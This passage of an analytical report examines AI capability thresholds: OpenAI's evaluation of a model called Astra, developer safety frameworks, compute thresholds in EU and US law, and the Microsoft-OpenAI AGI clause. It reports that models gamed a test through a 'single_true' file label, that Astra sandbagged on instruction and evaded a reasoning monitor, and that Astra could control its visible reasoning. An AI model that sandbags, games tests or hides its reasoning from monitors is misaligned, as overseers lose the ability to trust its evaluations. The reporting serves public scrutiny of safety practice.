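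Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. Astra declined to answer many of the questions on hands-on knowledge, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer to get an upper limit on its ability. Without that adjustment, Astra would have passed only two tests. The adjustment makes sense, since a model that knows how to culture a virus but won't explain it still has the knowledge. But the cut-offs are fragile. With 12 scientists, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of about the third- and fourth-best, so a different group could easily have produced a different cut-off.

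OpenAI had even less evidence to guide its Critical threshold. It used four tests of biological prediction, and for three of them it set the cut-off partly by surveying 14 outside experts. In one test, the model had to predict how small changes to a human protein called SHP2 would affect its function. The cut-off was 0.60 on a scale where higher is better, and Astra's best score was 0.40. OpenAI called the cut-offs preliminary and said they were difficult to set.

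The survey resembles the panels that set medical pass marks, but the experts surveyed had a harder job because nobody has observed a model that is only just capable of helping an expert create a new pathogen. They had to say what score on a harmless task would indicate that a model had reached that point.

The tests can also fail for ordinary reasons. In an earlier OpenAI test, a model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target. OpenAI retired the test after finding that some versions of its model had worked out the number of right answers from a label in the test's files that contained the phrase "single_true".

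A model could also fail on purpose, which is more worrying. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to hide this, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back in the real tests. But the result weakens the findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in self-improvement, because both rest partly on low scores. The cyber finding is safer in this respect because a model cannot fake a working attack by trying less hard.

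### A trial with novices in a laboratory

OpenAI's High level in biology concerns what a beginner could do with a model's help, which exam-style questions measure only indirectly. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested beginners directly in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from genetic material.

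Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). By then, OpenAI's o3 model had scored about 44 per cent on the virology problems in the table, twice the experts' average. So models that answered laboratory questions better than most specialists did not visibly help beginners finish the work. The Oxford study of medical advice found a similar gap between the models' own performance and that of the people using them.

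But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by four-fifths to nearly tripling it. If AI had doubled the chance, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

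Results on the individual tasks gave some sign that AI helped. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit at each step could matter over a long procedure, but the participants' results on the whole sequence did not show this.

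The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into virologists over a summer. Even rare successes matter for a catastrophic-weapons threshold, however, so the trial is weak evidence that those models were harmless. It also provides little evidence about newer models. OpenAI acknowledges in the Astra report that further laboratory studies could change its view that such a model belongs at High. Such studies take months, while the company went from its first warning about Astra to a release in four weeks.

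### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's levels

Anthropic sets similar thresholds in biology and chemistry. CB-1 applies to models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 applies to models that can help make new ones that could do far more damage. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Earlier that month, OpenAI had judged that Astra had reached the lower of its two comparable thresholds but not the higher.

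The companies differ more on automated AI research. Anthropic tests for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, while one of OpenAI's tests for its Critical threshold requires five times the 2024 pace for several months. If AI made research three times as fast for a year, it would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, assuming both measured speed in the same way. Both companies set a threshold because dangerous abilities might appear faster than people can prepare for them. Neither number follows from that concern, since nobody knows how much faster safety work could go.

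Both tests also give late results, because a company can confirm that progress has been faster for several months only after those months have passed. OpenAI calls its fivefold test a lagging indicator for this reason and pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist.

Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if the company added no protections. It defines several of them by their results. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks, for example, when it gives enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This definition is closer to what people fear than OpenAI's list of technical feats, but it is harder to check because an assessor has to estimate how many attackers there are and what they would do. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels so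 that it has time to respond. OpenAI gains some of that time by acting when it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a level.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 52 per cent.

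Almost none of the companies had stated a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. Such a limit would let a company calculate how effective its safeguards need to be, rather than only say that they are sufficient. For example, if 20 people a year tried to make a dangerous pathogen and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of success, one would succeed every 500 years on average. If a model raised each person's chance to one in 1,000, one would succeed every 50 years. A company that had promised to allow no more than one success every 200 years would then need safeguards that prevented three-quarters of the successes.

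All the inputs in this example are invented, and the real ones would be little better than guesses. If the company published its guesses, outsiders could still see its assumptions and dispute them.

Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally failed to say which abilities would make them pause development. OpenAI's Critical levels appear to be an exception as written, though Astra's case shows how much this depends on what a company counts as a halt. The scores assess the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and some of those documents have since changed, Anthropic's substantially.

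### When a developer moves its own line

Anthropic published its first framework in 2023 and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a policy under which it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes regular risk reports.

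Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model was above or below a threshold, and governments had been slow to act. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by a hostile state, might be impossible for any company to put in place alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

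The complaint about tests is well founded, as GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra both showed. The argument about competitors is harder to judge. It may be correct for a single company, but every company can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. A promise to stop is most useful when competition discourages stopping. Anthropic might not have kept the old promise under that pressure, and it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly. But the public still lost a fairly clear standard to hold the company to.

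OpenAI's framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The duty to announce is valuable, but OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase.

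OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. The chief executive, or someone he names, makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it and a board committee can ask for reports. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end the leadership's power to override the group, and to make its thresholds measurable and enforceable from outside the company.

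The board committee is the strongest of these checks, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's change of corporate structure, says the committee supposedly has the power to stop a release, and considers the Hugging Face incident the most significant test of that arrangement so far. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review at each of three stages: research, use by employees, and public release. The advisory group and the committee "may" be involved in these decisions, so it is unclear when they must be.

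### What developers know and what outsiders add

The best argument for letting developers set these thresholds is that they know the models. They can test a model months before anyone else has access to it, and they can act at once. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on a Thursday night, and on Friday it paused work and told the public. A regulator would have struggled to act that quickly. An outside body would also have had trouble writing useful thresholds in advance. By September, OpenAI had dropped the tests it once used for the High level in cybersecurity because its models were getting nearly everything right.

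But developers don't know everything about their models. According to Not For Private Gain, models in training at OpenAI had learned to exploit their training environment about two months before the company disclosed the July break-in. Knowing how a model works also doesn't show how much danger other people should have to accept from it. OpenAI gains from an early release, while the owners of a hospital's computers bear much of the harm if a dangerous model is wrongly passed. Practising doctors have a similar conflict of interest when they help to set the pass mark for newcomers, although their temptation is to set it too high.

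Outside evaluators help with measurement. SecureBio, a non-profit, ran its own virology test on Astra, which scored 57.8 per cent. That is close to OpenAI's figure of 55.8 per cent and is some evidence that OpenAI reported its results fairly. Irregular's results on fully hardened targets gave readers of the Astra report reason to question OpenAI's verdict. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could make it harder to monitor.

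These evaluators depend on OpenAI for access and time, and none of them could block Astra's release. The British institute had limited time with the model and could not finish testing how well people can monitor it when it works as an agent, so it made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. Under the framework, OpenAI seeks outside testing when it thinks a model warrants it and when the testing is "available and feasible".

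On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. An auditor with good access could have examined the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, and said whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. The accord also slightly eases Anthropic's worry about competitors, since rivals have made the same promises. But it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework also has to accept the thresholds the company wrote.

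OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit. For the first limit, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing. The two men said society should decide how far AI may go, but did not specify how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do.

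The article also shows that companies can slow down without a binding rule. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, and Anthropic delayed the start of training for new models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards.

Shared limits would require a common measure. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and combining it with other tests. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and changes smoothly as models improve. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the improvement from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders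 cannot check them.

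## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

The European Union, California and New York set thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Legislators need a rule that covers every developer and that each developer can apply before its model exists, which rules out hacking tests like the ones OpenAI ran on Astra.

Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, has practical advantages as a legal measure. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips and money in advance. Two engineers with the same records should reach similar totals, whereas they might disagree about whether a model can break into "many" systems. A model also can't lower the figure by deliberately failing tests.

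Compute has tracked general ability fairly well too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites data on 231 language models, in which those with more training compute were generally better at predicting the next piece of a text. Compute is much less closely linked to performance on any single task, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone culture a virus.

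### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and software adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors.

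For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working back from the error to see how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

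6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

The EU's threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, which Llama exceeds and V3 does not. If the calculation included all 671 billion of V3's parameters, its total would be 6.0 × 10^25, also above the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters. This is correct as a measure of arithmetic, because the other parameters are not used to process a given token.

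A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta reported about 31 million chip-hours for Llama, on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that comes to about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, fairly close to the first estimate.

The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when it had used slightly more than 10^25. Dishonest reports are a bigger problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' figures and have no independent technical means of checking them. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two kinds of estimate, protecting whistleblowers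 and asking cloud companies for records, though about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

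The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold, and it may learn this before training begins. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, when it notifies the Commission, that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark scores, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The provider can't use its safeguards as an argument, because the risks that make them necessary would remain. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

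The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Designation thus complements rebuttal, which only helps when the threshold wrongly includes a model. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* lists some of the grounds for designation, including the model's training data, its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

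Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's released model normally takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

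The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. This is a weakness because a small amount of extra training can make a model stop refusing dangerous requests. The guidelines bind neither providers nor the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

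### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same number. Illinois legislators have taken up a similar measure, SB 315.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
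| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | Above $500 million a year for the full duties | Above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
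| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The state laws let each company decide what its framework contains. California's attorney general can seek a fine against a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for setting the framework's danger levels too high.

Revenue is a second proxy. Unlike compute, it shows whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, which is a fair reason to exempt small firms. But a start-up with billions from investors and no revenue yet could train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and California would not require it to publish a framework. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead set a threshold based on training cost, at $100 million. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

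### Where the numbers came from

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 operations in 2023. The AI Act's recital calls it an "initial threshold" and describes compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's ability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the aim is to capture the most advanced models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, then the leading model. On that estimate, the threshold covered GPT-4 by a small margin and excluded nearly all other models.

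The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than that, or with more than 10^23 operations if the training data was mainly biological sequences. No known model had yet reached 10^26, so the threshold was meant for the next generation of models. It was to apply only until the Commerce Department worked out better criteria.

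President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California later adopted its compute threshold. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold but imposes much lighter duties. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

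The clearest record of how officials chose a compute threshold concerns a lower EU one, which helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Act's recitals suggest that models with at least a billion parameters should normally count. The Commission looked at eight widely used models of roughly that size and found that training them had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. It set the threshold at 10^23 for models that can generate language or turn text into images or video. It had earlier proposed a lower number because its examples included models built by academics and non-profits, and it raised the number after deciding that the Act should not cover models of that kind.

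In the Commission's view, training compute alone doesn't make a model general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't qualify, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

### Whether to raise or lower the line

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues' projections of the total for several dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

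Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26. They want regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think many models above 10^25 belong to an older generation that probably poses no systemic risk. But better training methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. To keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, legislators would have had to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026. To keep covering only the leading models, whose training compute has grown at least fourfold a year, they would have had to raise it to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.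 After three years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

The argument for a fixed level of ability is that a model that could help make a weapon in 2023 doesn't become harmless because newer models are better. The argument against it is that society may have adapted to that model, and no regulator could examine every model trained with more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, which points towards a threshold that rises as those models improve.

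Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about catastrophic risks from AI, also supported revising it. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. At the end of July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

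### What compute leaves out

In 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued that compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and ability is too uncertain and changes too quickly. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023. A year later the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed it, though by the six-times rule Llama had used about a fifth as much compute. Hooker also objected that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold had a clear scientific justification.

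Later models support her first point. DeepSeek released V3 five months after Llama 3.1 405B and reported that V3 did better on most tests, despite being trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by giving a smaller model extra training in reasoning than by building a bigger one. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually scale up the new method too.

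Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another by *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. Under the Commission's guidelines, the operations used to generate those outputs count toward the small model's total unless the resulting data are public, but the operations used to train the large model do not. If a developer used 5 × 10^25 operations to train the large model and 5 × 10^24 to distill it, the small model would fall below the threshold. New York's original bill covered distilled models if they cost more than $5 million to make.

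Training-compute thresholds also leave out inference, the computation done when a model is used. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a programming problem. If a user runs it 100 times and checks each answer automatically, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 per cent, assuming the attempts are independent. The extra runs do not change the model's training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing compute rule depends on training and that none imposes a duty because of inference.

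Erben and colleagues think this is reasonable because the customer often decides how long to run a model, while the law applies to the developer. Their argument is strongest for models already above the threshold, since evaluators can give those models many attempts and plenty of time. A model just below the threshold may never get such an evaluation, no matter how much its users can do with it.

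### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler anticipated much of this criticism in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which came out shortly before Hooker's paper. They propose that regulators use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use other evidence to decide what to do about them. Heim later co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues, which answers Hooker point by point and relies on the Commission's power to designate smaller models.

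This is a good defence of the EU's law, which has a second stage. It is less convincing for California's, under which developers can't argue that a model above the threshold should be exempt and officials can't add a dangerous model below it. Including harmless models matters less in California because the law mostly requires developers to publish and report information. But the law doesn't address Newsom's concern about small, specialised models. Age limits without a functional test have a similar defect.

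The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also concludes that compute is at best an initial filter. The forum represents leading developers, who generally prefer capability thresholds they define themselves. Heim and Koessler reached the same conclusion, so the developers' preference is not a reason to reject it, but a regulator that stopped using compute altogether might have to depend on the companies' own tests.

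### Proposed alternatives

Regulators could instead base thresholds on measured ability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose combining scores from several benchmarks into a single measure of general ability and setting a threshold for it, with precautions against companies deliberately scoring low. This would cover an efficient model like V3 if it scored well enough. But nobody can run the benchmarks until the model exists, so regulators would still need training compute as an early warning. Another study in the same collection suggests a threshold based on a model's reach, which matters because a moderately capable model with hundreds of millions of users can do harm on a large scale.

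A threshold based on training cost would be easier for the public to understand. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, but the price falls every year, and companies could argue over whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

Supporters of an international treaty would give compute a much larger role. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify a number. Two would ban training above 10^27 operations, one above 10^25 and one above 10^24. The strictest would also begin licensing or monitoring at 10^22. Two of the four would have prohibited Meta from training Llama 3.1 405B, and the other two would have required a licence or monitoring. Wrongly banning a harmless model does far more harm than requiring an unnecessary report, because the developer would have to abandon the model before anyone could test it.

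The Commission has been slower to develop other measures. In an internal note from February, it listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

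## The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

In 2019 Microsoft and OpenAI put a capability threshold into a contract. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received a licence to sell OpenAI's technology, but the licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Whoever decided that a system was AGI would therefore decide when Microsoft's rights ended. There was no agreed way to measure AGI, whereas a regulator can count the operations used to train a model.

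### What Microsoft stood to lose

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its 2019 contract with Microsoft used almost the same words, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI's board had the power to determine when the company had attained AGI, according to OpenAI's own account of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024). Such a system was excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models, but these would presumably have lost much of their value once customers could buy something far better. The exclusion was also meant to keep the most powerful system out of an investor's hands, in line with the mission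 of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI, which was to make AGI benefit everyone.

The definition is hard to apply. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks which humans the system must outperform, and points out that the economic value of many jobs is difficult to define. The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 70 care and warehouse workers who earn $30,000 each and 30 office workers who earn $100,000 each. An AI system that outperformed all the office workers and none of the others would cover 30 per cent of the jobs but 59 per cent of the wages ($3 million out of $5.1 million). It would count as AGI if the board measured work by wages rather than by number of workers.

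Another difficulty is that the law may keep a capable system out of work such as surgery, so nobody could see how well it does the job. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Levels of AGI* (2023) that a definition should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it. That avoids the legal obstacle, but somebody then has to infer performance at work from tests.

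### The reported $100 billion test

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported, citing documents that OpenAI gave to investors, that a 2023 agreement between the companies had made the threshold for AGI financial. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the report second-hand.

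Wired gave a slightly different account in June 2025, reporting that the contract contained two tests. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI by itself under the charter definition, but Microsoft had to agree before OpenAI could claim to have passed the profit test, termed "sufficient AGI" in the contract. Neither company has published the 2023 agreement, so it is unclear how the two tests related to each other.

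Profit is a poor proxy for general intelligence. Three companies with equally capable systems might make little money if they competed on price, while a company with a limited but popular product could make a lot. The profit test makes more sense as a repayment condition. OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, and the reported figure meant that Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay those returns in full.

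The $100 billion profit threshold was also far off. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was more than $20 billion, and the company was losing money. Even if it had kept a quarter of that revenue as profit every year, it would have needed about 20 years to reach $100 billion. But the reported wording required only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that it had met the threshold, and the two companies would have needed someone to decide whether the forecast was sound.

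### Why each company wanted a different judge

By 2025 Microsoft had committed more than $13 billion to OpenAI and built many of its products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had the right to declare AGI, and a premature declaration would have hurt Microsoft. OpenAI worried that if Microsoft could veto a declaration, Microsoft might keep its licence to a system that the clause was written to exclude.

Their opinions about the technology matched these interests. According to OODA Loop's summary of a press report based on unnamed sources, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that such a benchmark could be reached, and his company was pushing to remove the clause. Both men may have been sincere, but neither would have been a good judge of a question worth so much to his own company. Both had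 also been dismissive of the term, as The Decoder noted. Nadella had scoffed at companies that award themselves AGI milestones, and in August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term".

OpenAI had an incentive to find that it had reached AGI, because that would have freed it from obligations to its largest partner, whereas its safety thresholds gave it an incentive to find that they had not been reached.

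Microsoft had the means to make OpenAI negotiate. It had supplied 85 per cent of the capital from limited partners under the 2019 agreement, which gave it an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. In 2025 OpenAI needed to restructure because a funding round led by SoftBank depended on it. The new arrangement for judging AGI was therefore part of a larger deal, in which Microsoft also received a stake of about 27 per cent and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of cloud services.

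### From a panel to fixed dates

Under the agreement of 28 October 2025, which OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) announced in a shared text, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In that text, OpenAI declares AGI first, although some news reports said the panel alone would decide. The panel could have stopped a premature declaration, but it apparently couldn't have acted if OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it.

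The agreement also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft's licence for models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". But the research methods, the exclusive rights and the payments still depended on the threshold. A declaration would also benefit Microsoft by ending the limits on training compute for any models it built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI, though the companies set these limits well above the size of existing systems.

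The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. The organizations that run American medical exams disclose more about the panels that recommend their pass marks. Independent members would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but they would still have applied a standard written by two companies with money at stake.

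On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new investment and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed. They did not publish the definition.

Two months later they changed the terms again. The table compares the October agreement with the amended one that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April.

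| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
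| Where developers can get direct access to OpenAI's models | With some exceptions, only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

The April announcement does not mention AGI or a panel. It says that the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison, a software developer, takes to mean that the AGI clause is dead. His inference is sound for the payments, which now depend on a date and a cap. The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. It is less clear what happened to the rights to research methods.

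Microsoft posted the amendment on its blog the same day. The panel arrangement had lasted six months, and neither company ever announced that it had appointed anyone to the panel. OpenAI had also announced no declaration for a panel to verify.

Both companies gained from dropping the threshold. OpenAI can sell through Amazon and Google, and Microsoft no longer risks losing its income over a disputed judgement about a machine. They exchanged that judgement for a date, the end of 2030, which needs no expert to check. Parliament made a similar exchange when it abolished the presumption about children aged 10 to 13. But a date can't serve the clause's original purpose, because if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft will have a licence to it, whether or not that is wise.

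### Measuring AGI against a well-educated adult

A better definition of AGI might have saved the clause. In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A system could meet this definition without anyone finding a profitable use for it.

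To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, developed by psychologists who studied which mental abilities tend to go together in people. They chose ten domains, each worth 10 per cent, and set the level for AGI at 100 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57 per cent.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
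| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

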